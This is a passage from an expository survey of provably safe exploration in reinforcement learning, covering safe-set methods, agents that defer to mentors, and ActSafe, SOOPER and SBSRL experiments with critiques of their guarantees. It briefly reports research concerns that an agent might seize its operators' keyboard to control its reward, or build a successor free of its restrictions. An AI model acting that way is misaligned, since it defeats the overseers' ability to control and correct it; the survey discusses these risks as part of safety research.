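(ε + η) × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)),

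where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the agent's policy. If the difference is larger, the agent must have passed through a state it knew less well, and it has measured the dynamics there. If the difference is smaller, the agent has come close to the informative state it was aiming for. It learns something either way, and as in SafeOpt's proof, there is only a limited amount to learn.

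The same sum shows that the guarantee weakens as L grows. Over the 31 steps planned in the simulations, noise bounded by 0.001 could alone add up to a deviation of 0.031 if L is 1, about 0.18 if L is 1.1, and about 575 if L is 1.5. The accuracy guaranteed by the theorem is limited by the noise multiplied by factors of this kind, so the guarantee means very little for systems that magnify small errors quickly.

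Prajapat and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent always stays within its limits and finishes exploring after a finite number of rounds. By then it has certified every policy that is safe by some margin and can be reached from known safe policies through gradual changes, with every policy along the way also safe. Other safe policies remain out of reach, like SafeOpt's safe islands.

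For a common kernel, the paper also proves a lower limit on the number of measurements that any method needs in the worst case. With six state variables and an accuracy of 0.01, and leaving out constants, this limit is about a million measurements, while the paper's own guarantee requires almost a trillion. The paper describes the two as matching up to a factor in an exponent, but in this example they differ by a factor of roughly a million.

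The agent does all this without resets. *ActSafe* (2024), by contrast, proves safety for agents that learn in separate episodes, and someone or something must return the agent to a starting state after each one. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that also keeps a safe action available at every step, by making each plan end in a safe region. According to Prajapat and colleagues, controllers of this type generally lack a guarantee that the agent learns its dynamics well enough.

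The practical algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as far as its task requires. It stops exploring when the best reward possible under any model that the data allow is close to the worst-case reward of its best safe plan. It always has a safe plan for returning but seldom carries it out, because it makes a new plan from wherever it is after each useful measurement. The proof that SageDynX ends up close to optimal also assumes that the agent already knows its dynamics accurately inside the safe region, and it covers rewards only over a limited planning horizon.

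In simulation, SageDynX controlled a drone following a heart-shaped route in wind and a car driving round a track. The researchers added up how far each agent strayed from the path of an agent that knew the dynamics exactly. SageDynX's total was about a tenth of the total for either an agent that never learned or one that finished exploring before starting the task. They observed no safety violations. Computing a sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds, roughly half of one simulated time step.

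The agents checked their plans against only 15 sampled models of the dynamics, and the researchers left out the extra safety margin that the theory requires for such sampling. The drone also started with data from 256 combinations of states and controls spread over its whole permitted range. Such data are easy to generate in a simulator, but for a real drone someone would have to collect them, probably including some at speeds and angles that a cautious explorer would avoid.

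*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes an algorithm that alternates between improving the agent's model of the environment and enlarging the zone in which the agent can operate safely. A better model allows a larger zone, which in turn provides more data for the model. The algorithm continues until neither can improve further. There were no safety violations in tests on classic control tasks.

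### What a designer has to supply

SafeMDP, Safe Stochastic Explorer and SageDynX all need a seed region, a safety quantity that the agent can measure, and a notion of which states are similar.

| Method | Seed region | Safety quantity | Similar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | States with safe routes between them | Height difference between cells, for the rover | Places close together on the map |
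| Safe Stochastic Explorer | States the agent can stay among despite random moves | A hazard reading at each position | Positions close together |
| SageDynX | States the agent can stay among under every model its data allow | Position and speed, compared with known limits | Similar states with similar controls |

These seed regions are harder to provide than SafeOpt's, which can be a single safe setting. The agent must be able to stay inside its seed region indefinitely. A drone can do this by hovering, but an aeroplane would need something like a stable circling pattern.

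Which states count as similar depends on how the designer describes them. In another simulation by Shinde and colleagues, a robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any by more than about 18 degrees. The researchers recorded the arm's position relative to each container, so the agent's old readings stayed valid when a container moved. If they had recorded the arm's position on the table instead, those readings would have become useless.

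In 55 trials, the arm reached its goal 82% of the time and committed violations in 3.6%. When it assumed more randomness, it succeeded in 76% of trials and committed no violations. A version that ignored randomness succeeded in 36% and committed violations in 51%. The method lacks the guarantee of a safe return, since a moving container can block the way back.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on deterministic dynamics, Gaussian processes or Lipschitz continuity. It instead uses conformal prediction, which bases its error bounds on a model's past errors on recorded data. These bounds still depend on new situations resembling the recorded ones.

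## Proofs for agents that ask a mentor

Every method so far needs new situations to resemble old ones in some way the designer can rely on. If the next step may be unlike anything before it, an agent can't tell from its own data whether that step is safe. That knowledge has to come from outside the agent, usually from a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that the agent can ask to choose an action.

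In a small environment, the agent could copy the mentor, taking an action only if it has seen the mentor take it in the same state. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that this fails in complex environments, where the same state rarely recurs and an action that was safe before may not be safe now. The agent therefore needs a rule for when to ask, and it should ask less and less often because the mentor's time is valuable.

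### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues presented alongside their theorem on destruction or incapacitation, never explores by itself. On most steps it takes the action that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. To explore, it lets a mentor act instead. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but the designers must trust the mentor not to cause the harm they fear.

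Mentee is uncertain both about its environment and about the policy its mentor follows, and it can learn about both by watching the mentor act. The probability that it hands over the next step is a sum over lessons of every length m:

sum over m of 1/(m(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × expected information gain from m steps of the mentor's actions}.

The agent averages the last factor over the past m steps, so a lesson that looked worthwhile tends to continue. The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. With η = 0.1, a one-step lesson worth 5 bits contributes 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the probability.

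Cohen and colleagues proved that if Mentee doesn't become ever more farsighted, its probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero, and the value of its policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy.

The first result holds because the agent's priors have finite entropy, which is also why the exploration of the curious agent Inq fades. Suppose the probability of starting an m-step lesson stayed above some level ε at infinitely many moments. Each of those lessons would have an expected information gain above a fixed amount, and the mentor would complete it with probability at least ε^m. The agent would then expect to gain infinite information, which is impossible. In the experiment below, for instance, Mentee considered 15 possible sets of moves for its mentor in each of 100 cells, which amounts to about 391 bits of uncertainty.

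The second result follows from the first. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, and it would change its behaviour if its own policy were earning less.

As with Inq, the proof allows the exploration probabilities to add up to infinity, so Mentee may keep asking forever at longer and longer intervals. Endless exploration was deadly for Inq, but Mentee's only takes up the mentor's time.

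Mentee was tested in the 10 × 10 grid where Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq fell into traps and lost 30 points at every later step. Its mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random rather than seeking out the reward dispensers. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. It outperformed the three other agents and earned more on average than its mentor.

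Cohen and colleagues concede that only Mentee's exploration is safe. If its beliefs generalise badly, it can still destroy itself while maximising reward. The grid was unlikely to expose this weakness, because Mentee initially gave every cell a one-in-four chance of containing a trap. Entering an unknown cell would have been worth at most

0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 1 = −6.75

points per step, so an agent maximising reward had good reason to stay out. If the prior had put the chance of a trap at 1 in 100, the same upper limit would have been +0.69, and Mentee might have walked into a trap without asking anyone.

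### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that is also cautious when it isn't exploring. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their total probability exceeds β. It then scores each policy by how well it does in the worst of these models for that policy, and follows the policy with the highest score.

Suppose an agent can turn an unlabelled valve or leave it alone, and leaving it alone is worth 0.5 in every model. Turning it is worth 0.9 in a model with probability 60%, 0.7 in one with probability 30%, and 0 in one with probability 8%, which predicts a disaster. An agent maximising expected reward would turn the valve, since that is worth at least 0.75 on average. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 would too, because the first two models cover 90% of its belief and the worst case among them is 0.7. With β = 0.95 the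 agent has to include the third model, so it leaves the valve alone.

To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It asks the mentor when the value the sampled mentor would achieve in the sampled world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever all its options have a worst-case value of 0. As with Mentee, the probability of asking tends to zero and the agent ends up doing at least as well as the mentor.

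The main safety result is that, for any event E that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it first. The proof uses a hypothetical twin of the real world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Observations made before E therefore can't make the twin less plausible relative to the real world. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent considers, so causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor.

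This reverses the argument behind the theorem on destruction or incapacitation, in which an imaginary world that rewards one more attempt forces the agent to keep trying. Here, an imaginary world that punishes the first attempt deters the agent from trying. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but a program must be able to recognise E from the agent's history within set limits on time and memory.

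The probability of failure is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the real world and c is the prior probability of its twin relative to that. If w is 1% and c is 1 in 1,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor takes every action, which should make w much larger in practice.

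A pessimistic agent can still behave differently from its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer testing for a biased coin will eventually become 99% certain of a bias, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

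The safety theorem still applies if the observer's test is simple enough. A very pessimistic agent is then unlikely to make the choice that convinces the observer, so the mentor must usually make it, after the agent asks for help. The theorem limits who takes the last step towards a new event, but the agent may already have taken every earlier step.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages a dangerous kind of experiment. An agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on the number they type at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities would expect little reward from doing so in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter. Their agent is also practical to compute only when its class of models is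 very simple.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler successor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new and could lose a great deal. It maximises expected reward, but hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or lower. Since the best possible value is 1, the agent will defer if it assigns a probability of at least 2/(L + 1) to rewards being −L forever, which is 0.2% when L = 999.

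This guarantee holds with certainty, so it is stronger than the earlier agent's. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent never triggers the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in K doubles the L required. The upper limit on how often the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to L, so protection against complicated events may require a lot of the mentors' time.

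The agent also hands over control at random to learn from its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen proved how fast it catches up with the best mentor, which the earlier papers on Mentee and the pessimistic agent don't do. Over the first T steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than that mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). But the agent keeps handing over control often for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem leaves the mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and still about 4% around step one trillion.

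No computer can run this agent exactly, and it doesn't distinguish between good and bad novelty. The agent also can't be the first to achieve an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has. An exploration drive would be of limited use, because the agent would have to leave the newest discoveries to its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

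### Act if the state is familiar, otherwise ask

The agents described so far calculate with probabilities over whole worlds, which is rarely practical. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use no world-models in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of survival is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

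They first proved that, in general, an agent must keep asking its mentor or face almost certain catastrophe. If the fraction of steps on which it asks tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range has 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of death of 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies independently from section to section. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other sections, which account for about 90% of steps, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

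Plaut and colleagues proved, however, that both the regret and the rate of asking tend to zero as the planned length of the run grows if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. For example, a driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance has such a policy, because a single number describes it. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if no adversary can choose the exact situations. Both are standard measures of how hard a class is to learn.

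This result again relies on a smoothness assumption, called *local generalization*. If the agent uses an answer the mentor gave in a nearby state, the agent's risk can differ from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the states. The agent does not need to know L, unlike the Lipschitz constant in SafeOpt's certification rule.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test of familiarity:

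1. The learner, which would do well if no mistake were fatal, proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored answers for a state within distance ε of the current one where the mentor chose the same action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks, follows the mentor's answer and stores it.

The agent also asks at random now and then, to train the learner.

The learner keeps the number of mistakes small, and the familiarity test limits the risk added by each mistake to at most L × ε. A sequel by Plaut and colleagues gives specific settings. Under these, if the agent takes a million steps, states are described by one number, and L = 1, the agent asks about 32,000 times and makes about 32 mistakes, leaving out constants and logarithms. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most about 3%. For a longer run, the designer chooses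 a smaller ε, and the total extra risk falls even though the agent takes more steps.

The rate of asking falls very slowly when states have many dimensions, because the agent needs answers from all over the space. The formula gives about 100 million steps for the rate to fall to 1% with one dimension, and 10⁴⁴ steps with ten.

The sequel also covers environments with irreversible moves and no resets, where the agent has to earn reward as well as survive. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. The theorems about Mentee and the two pessimistic agents compare agent and mentor only from the agent's current situation onward, so an agent that had already ruined its prospects could still count as matching its mentor.

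Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's expected shortfall over T steps is at most T + 1 times its extra risk of catastrophe, as long as rewards also satisfy local generalization. If that risk tends to zero, so does the average shortfall per step. They did this by showing that the agent visits roughly the same states as the mentor would have. However, the agent has to know the class of policies its mentor might follow and measure distances between states perfectly. Measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major open problem.

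### How the rule compares with a safe set

The set of familiar states plays much the same role as a safe set. It starts from a few trusted points, includes the states within a certain distance of each one, and grows as the agent collects answers.

| | Safe set | Familiar-or-ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agent may act | Its data put the option's safety above a threshold | The mentor chose the same action in a nearby state |
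| What the designer supplies | A seed set, a measurable safety quantity, and a Lipschitz constant or kernel | A mentor, a class of policies, and a measure of distance |
| What happens at the edge | The agent stays inside | The agent asks and follows the answer |
| What the proof limits | The chance of any violation | The extra risk compared with the mentor |

An agent that asks a mentor can get past the unsafe gaps that stop SafeOpt. In the earlier row of six options, SafeOpt could never reach the safe option 5 because option 4 was unsafe. A mentor who knew about option 5 could choose it. The familiar-or-ask rule is also easier to apply to general agents because it doesn't need a safety quantity that the agent can measure.

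But the rule gives no certificate for any single action. It doesn't require anyone to know L, so there may be nobody who can say how dangerous a mistake at distance ε is. It also has no counterpart to SafeOpt's expanders. The agent asks about the states it happens to reach and doesn't look for the question whose answer would make the most new states familiar.

Without a mentor, the agent can only decline to act in unfamiliar situations, and it learns nothing by declining. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut studied this case with an agent that acts only within a trusted region around the inputs it knows, and stops acting where its data show that acting is harmful. Inside the region, the agent may act until it has evidence of harm, whereas a safe set requires evidence of safety before the agent acts. Some limit like the trusted region is necessary. If inputs can be so extreme that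 their average distance from the familiar ones is infinite, an agent that always acts on the first input can have an infinite expected loss.

### Mentors who cannot recognise danger

In all these proofs, the mentor chooses actions and doesn't have to judge the agent's. For example, a chemist may never have mixed two particular substances because no procedure calls for it, and may not know that the mixture explodes. The chemist is safe as a mentor, but as an overseer who blocks dangerous actions, the chemist wouldn't stop the agent from mixing them. Cohen and colleagues accept that blocking is the better method if people can recognise risky actions as they arise, because it interferes less with a successful agent. But they expect that in many complex environments, mentors avoid some dangers only because those dangers are complicated and unfamiliar.

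With such a mentor, Mentee still explores safely, but it could mix the substances itself while maximising reward. The pessimistic agent probably wouldn't be the first to mix them, even if no one knew of the danger. That protection ends if the mentor mixes them by accident even once and the agent survives, because the event then has a precedent. A large L makes the golden-handcuffs agent more robust to such accidents, because the number of times an event must have happened before the agent would trigger it grows roughly in proportion to L.

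Handing over control in an unfamiliar situation carries its own risk, because the agent's earlier actions may have created the situation. The chemist's habits are safe in an ordinary laboratory but may be useless in one the agent has rearranged. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their guarantee requires mentors to stay safe even when they inherit the results of other policies' actions, and say researchers need to study how feasible this is. The familiar-or-ask agent is less exposed to this problem because, under its assumptions, it visits roughly the states the mentor would have visited.

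However, that agent inherits its mentor's blind spots. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, and the theorem's lower bound for the agent is slightly below that. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application altogether if no mentor is almost always safe. A single bad answer can also do repeated damage, because the agent may reuse it in every state within ε without asking again.

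## Simulated experiments with information-seekers held inside a safe set

The agents in the lava-and-ice study had a drive for information, but nothing kept them out of the lava. In *ActSafe* (presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025), Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues gave one agent both an information drive and a safety bound, and compared it with agents that lacked the bound.

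### An information-seeker with no bound

The drive comes from an earlier algorithm, OPAX (Optimistic Active Exploration). Sukhija, Treven and colleagues designed it in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) for an agent that has no task yet. The agent only tries to learn a system's dynamics, so that someone can use the finished model for any later task. It learns in episodes of T steps, each ending with a reset.

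Before each episode, the agent looks for the policy that would teach it the most. Sukhija and colleagues proved that the information gain from one episode is at most

½ × the sum of log(1 + v / σ²),

where the sum runs over every step and every state variable, v is the model's variance at that step, and σ² is the noise variance. Each term is the familiar information value of a single Gaussian-process measurement. The agent maximises this upper limit, which sends it wherever its model is least certain. It has to plan with a model that is still partly wrong, so it assumes that, of all the movements its confidence bounds allow, the most informative ones will happen.

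For common smooth kernels, the paper proves that the agent's uncertainty tends to zero at every state and action that some policy can reach within an episode. That is ideal for building a model, but the reachable states include the harmful ones.

OPAX explores well. It learned a model of a simulated robot arm with four blocks, a system with 58 state variables. The researchers then used the model to plan picking up, throwing and flipping the blocks, with success rates that at least matched those of the best competing explorers.

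### How ActSafe adds the bound

In ActSafe, each step has a cost as well as a reward, such as a cost of 1 for each collision. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a budget d. This standard is looser than SafeMDP's ban on unsafe states, and because of the resets, an ActSafe agent doesn't need returnability either. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* also uses a stricter standard than ActSafe. Its limit must hold at every step forever, so an agent can't stay safe just by stopping right before it would break the limit.

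Each episode of exploration has five steps:

1. The agent fits a Gaussian process to all the movements it has observed so far.
2. It considers every model of the dynamics that lies within the confidence bounds.
3. It keeps only the policies whose expected cost is within budget under the worst of these models.
4. From those policies, it picks the one that would pass through the most epistemic uncertainty, planning optimistically as OPAX does.
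5. It runs that policy for one episode and adds the new data.

After a set number of episodes, the agent swaps the intrinsic reward for the task reward but keeps the cost test.

Suppose a hard push would take a cart between 0.3 and 0.6 metres from the centre of its track, depending on the friction, and the safety limit is 0.5 metres. The agent rejects the push, however informative it would be. A gentler push that ends between 0.2 and 0.4 metres stays within the limit and reveals something about the friction. If the predicted range for the hard push then narrows to between 0.4 and 0.48 metres, the agent may make the hard push.

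The version in the proof is more restrictive. It adds a new policy only if it is close to one that is already in the safe set:

worst-case cost of the old policy + D(new, old) ≤ d.

D is an upper limit on how much the expected cost can differ between the two policies. The rule has the same form as SafeOpt's certification rule, with policies in place of options. But D grows very quickly over many steps. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and both Lipschitz constants are 1. If two policies' actions differ by 0.001 in every state, D is about 100, the highest possible cost of an episode. To certify a new policy with one unit of budget to spare, the agent could change its actions by only about 0.00001. The practical versions drop D and apply the worst-case test to each policy directly, which is still safe if the confidence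 bounds are right.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz continuous, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the designer can supply at least one safe starting policy. The dynamics must also have an RKHS norm below a known limit, which the designer can misjudge. Under these conditions, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the agent's policy is within budget in every episode. After enough exploration, the agent can also find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best it could have reached through a chosen number of rounds of safe expansion.

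The required number of episodes grows at least in proportion to T⁶/ε². Doubling the length of an episode therefore multiplies this number by at least 64, and for episodes of 1,000 steps the factor T⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. A designer can't use the theorem to decide when to stop exploring, and in the experiments the researchers fixed the length of the exploration phase.

### Ten episodes with a pendulum and a cart

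The first experiments used Gaussian processes, as in the theorem, on two small simulated systems. One was a pendulum, with a cost for any angular speed above 6 and a budget of zero. The other was a cart-pole (a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it), with a cost for any position more than 0.5 from the centre and a budget of 0.75 per episode.

ActSafe, OPAX, and a version of ActSafe without pessimism each explored every system for ten episodes without a task reward. The version without pessimism judged costs by its model's best guess. Each agent then used its learned model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright.

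ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring, even on the cart-pole, where its budget allowed a small amount. OPAX and the version of ActSafe without pessimism both broke the limits. Plots of the pendulum's movements show that OPAX and ActSafe both covered the range of angles and speeds well, but OPAX far exceeded the speed limit.

The failure without pessimism is more informative because that agent did have a cost test. For a policy right at the limit, a best guess of its cost will be too low about half the time. An information drive makes this worse by favouring policies that pass through poorly understood states, where the best guess is least reliable. An agent with this drive therefore needs a wider safety margin than one that repeats familiar behaviour.

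Because of its caution, ActSafe earned a lower reward on the final task than either of the other agents. The paper plots the rewards on a normalised scale and gives no numerical values. The comparison also doesn't show whether ActSafe had learned a poorer model or its cost test had ruled out the best ways to swing the pole.

The zero-cost result doesn't test the theorem directly, because the agent didn't calculate the true worst case. For each plan, it simulated a number of trajectories, drawing each step's outcome independently from the model, and used the one with the highest cost. This can badly underestimate the effect of a persistent error. Suppose the model's uncertainty about a cart's movement is 1 millimetre per step, but the model is wrong by 2 millimetres in the same direction at every step. After 100 steps, the cart is 200 millimetres from where the model predicted. In the simulated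 trajectories, the errors mostly cancel out, so the worst of 30 would typically be only about 20 millimetres off. The approximation was good enough for these two systems over ten episodes.

### Learning from camera images

The researchers then tested ActSafe on Safety-Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The agent saw only camera images. Its policy had 750,000 parameters, whereas SafeOpt and related methods typically tune a handful, and most of the proof no longer applies at this scale.

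| The proof assumes | The camera version has |
|---|---|
| Confidence bounds that contain the true dynamics | Several neural networks, whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty |
| A test against the worst plausible model | Predicted cost plus a penalty for disagreement, with a weight set by hand |
| Exact knowledge of the current state | Camera images, which a network compresses |
| A policy known to be safe at the start | A warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations carried no penalty |
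| An exact search among the safe policies | An optimiser whose own safety guarantee needs unbiased estimates, which the agent can't be sure of having |

Disagreement between networks is a weaker signal than a confidence bound, because if all the networks make the same mistake, they agree and the penalty disappears.

The warm-up took 200 episodes, or 4% of the five million training steps. *ActSafe* presents it as a stand-in for data that people might collect under supervision. For a physical robot, though, those episodes could be the most dangerous part of the process, and the experiment doesn't address how to make them safe.

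Over 10 runs per task, ActSafe exceeded the safety budget much less than three rival methods did, though it still exceeded it at times. It earned slightly less reward than the rival method LAMBDA, at a much lower safety cost. The results were similar with Doggo, a more complex robot. In another test, a simulated humanoid had to walk through a field of poles, and ActSafe exceeded its safety limits far less often than OPAX while making comparable progress.

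Staying within budget is also a fairly lenient test. The budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, and the researchers estimated each policy's cost by averaging over 50 episodes. A policy with 49 episodes of zero cost and one that cost 1,000 would average 20 and pass. That may be acceptable if the cost comes from bumping a vase, but not if a single bad episode destroys the robot.

The choice of optimiser also mattered. ActSafe's optimiser adds a penalty that rises steeply as the predicted cost approaches the budget. When the researchers replaced it with a more common method, which raises the penalty for costs only gradually, the agent no longer stayed within budget throughout training, even with the same warm-up data. A correct safety rule therefore isn't enough if the optimiser can violate it while searching for a policy.

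### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) objects that ActSafe ignores the task while it explores, so its performance in that phase can be arbitrarily poor. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward and information together from the start. It begins with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and keeps that policy as a fallback.

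At every step, the agent proposes an action and carries it out only if

cost so far + pessimistic forecast < budget.

The forecast covers the cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy from then on, plus a margin for uncertainty. The algorithm discounts later costs. If the budget is 25 and the agent has used 10, it may take an action with a forecast of 12. If the forecast is 16, the cautious policy takes over. This is like handing control to a mentor, except that the agent checks before acting whether the cautious policy could still keep it within budget afterwards.

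The agent practises in simulated episodes that it generates with its learned model. An episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can safely earn more by itself. Without this termination rule, it kept incurring high costs in the cart-pole and race-car simulations.

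Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays within budget in every episode. They also limited its total shortfall compared with the best safe policy to a multiple of

γ^(7/2) × √N,

where N is the number of episodes and γ is the limit on total information gain. If γ stayed constant, the average shortfall per episode would fall tenfold between episode 100 and episode 10,000. But if γ doubled in that time, the limit would rise elevenfold and cancel the improvement.

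The assumptions are similar to ActSafe's, but with the demanding requirement that the cautious policy's expected cost from every state be no higher than the best safe policy's. The requirement covers even states that only the explorer would enter. Training on ordinary driving, for example, may not include those states.

SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout five runs of each of five simulated tasks, whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. Its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. The researchers also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within the cost limit, and its final reward was about twice the cautious policy's.

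A good fallback also helps the agent learn. When the researchers replaced the cautious policy with a simple instruction to brake in one simulated navigation task, the agent still stayed within budget but learned more slowly. Agents that had to learn their exploration policy from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes.

### Testing each plan against sampled models

ActSafe's proof needs the worst of infinitely many models, and its experiments replace that with a shortcut. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to close this gap. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number of complete models from the Gaussian process before learning starts. As data come in, it trims each model to fit the current confidence bounds. A policy must satisfy

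expected cost ≤ budget − margin

under every one of the models. With enough models, at least one will probably be close to the true dynamics everywhere, and the margin covers the remaining difference.

An SBSRL agent maximises the task reward, but its policy must pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement, whereas an ActSafe agent explores for as many episodes as its designer has chosen.

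Vignola and colleagues proved that the agent stays within budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ and stops exploring after a finite number of episodes. Its policy is then within ε of the best policy it could have reached through gradual, safe changes.

With four state variables, an RKHS norm of up to 3 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 150 million models, not counting the term for how close the best model must be. The experiments used 30 models. The paper acknowledges that the theoretical number can be large but reports that far fewer were enough in practice.

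On the pendulum and cart-pole, SBSRL stayed within its limits in all five runs and earned nearly the best possible reward. A version of SBSRL that tested policies only against the average model broke the limits on both systems, like the version of ActSafe without pessimism. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with exploration phases of three or five episodes.

These main results came from drawing each step independently, which the proof doesn't cover. Vignola and colleagues separately tested the method used in the proof, again with 30 models, and found similar rewards and no violations. A variant that drew fresh models after every episode had slight violations on the cart-pole.

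For larger problems, SBSRL uses five neural networks instead of sampled Gaussian-process models, and the paper states that this version "does not inherit the GP theorems". The researchers ran it 25 times in each of five simulated tasks, starting from five sets of initial training, and it stayed within budget in every episode. They also trained it on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy and ran it on a real race car. Over 75 episodes in each of three runs, the car improved on that policy and stayed within a budget that allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the average forecast incurred higher costs.

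### Changing the drive and the bound separately

The experiments with OPAX and the average-model agents change the bound and leave the drive in place, while others change the drive. *ActSafe* adapted three Safety-Gym tasks so that the agent received little or no reward until it came close to its target. On all three, ActSafe did much better than an agent that collected data for the task reward alone, and it broke its budget only once. On a cart-pole task with equally rare rewards, neither the reward-only agent nor a randomly acting one found a useful policy. This matches the earlier result for the optimiser confined to SafeOpt's safe set.

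A stronger drive to explore isn't always better. Wendl and colleagues varied the weight on uncertainty in a cart-pole task and found that an intermediate value gave the best overall performance. With a low weight, the agent failed to expand its safe region, and with a high one it spent too much time exploring. In SBSRL, when the exploration requirement was set too high, the agent soon found that no safe policy could meet it, so exploration ended early and the agent behaved almost as if it had no drive to explore.

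In theory, if the uncertainty estimates are right, the strength of the drive doesn't affect safety, because every policy has to pass the same cost test. But if the model is overconfident about a hazardous region, a stronger drive gives the agent more chances to discover the error by breaking the limit.

Researchers can also vary the strength of the bound while keeping the drive fixed. On the cart-pole, Wendl and colleagues found that a larger penalty for uncertainty consistently kept the agent within budget with little loss of reward. Pessimism mattered more when conditions changed. In one ActSafe experiment, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulation before the researchers altered the robot's motor gearing and the floor's damping. Without pessimism and the specialised optimiser, the agent sometimes exceeded its budget after the change. Pessimism made it safer but sometimes reduced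 its reward.

A bound can speed up learning. On the cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned a good policy after one million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million and broke the limits while exploring. The researchers explain that ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller space to explore. The bound helped because the reward was for balancing the pole near the centre of the track, well inside the safe region. ActSafe would have had to stay away from a reward beyond the limits, even though OPAX could have found it.

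## Experiments that test the assumptions behind the guarantees

Almost none of the experiments so far used confidence bounds as wide as the proofs require. Most of the agents stayed safe anyway, which could mean that narrow bounds are good enough or that the test problems were easy. Fiedler and colleagues examined this by running SafeOpt on artificial functions that they knew completely, so they could count every error.

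### How wide the bounds have to be

The *confidence multiplier* is the number of standard deviations between SafeOpt's prediction and each of its bounds. The tightest formula that Fiedler and colleagues found for it comes from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

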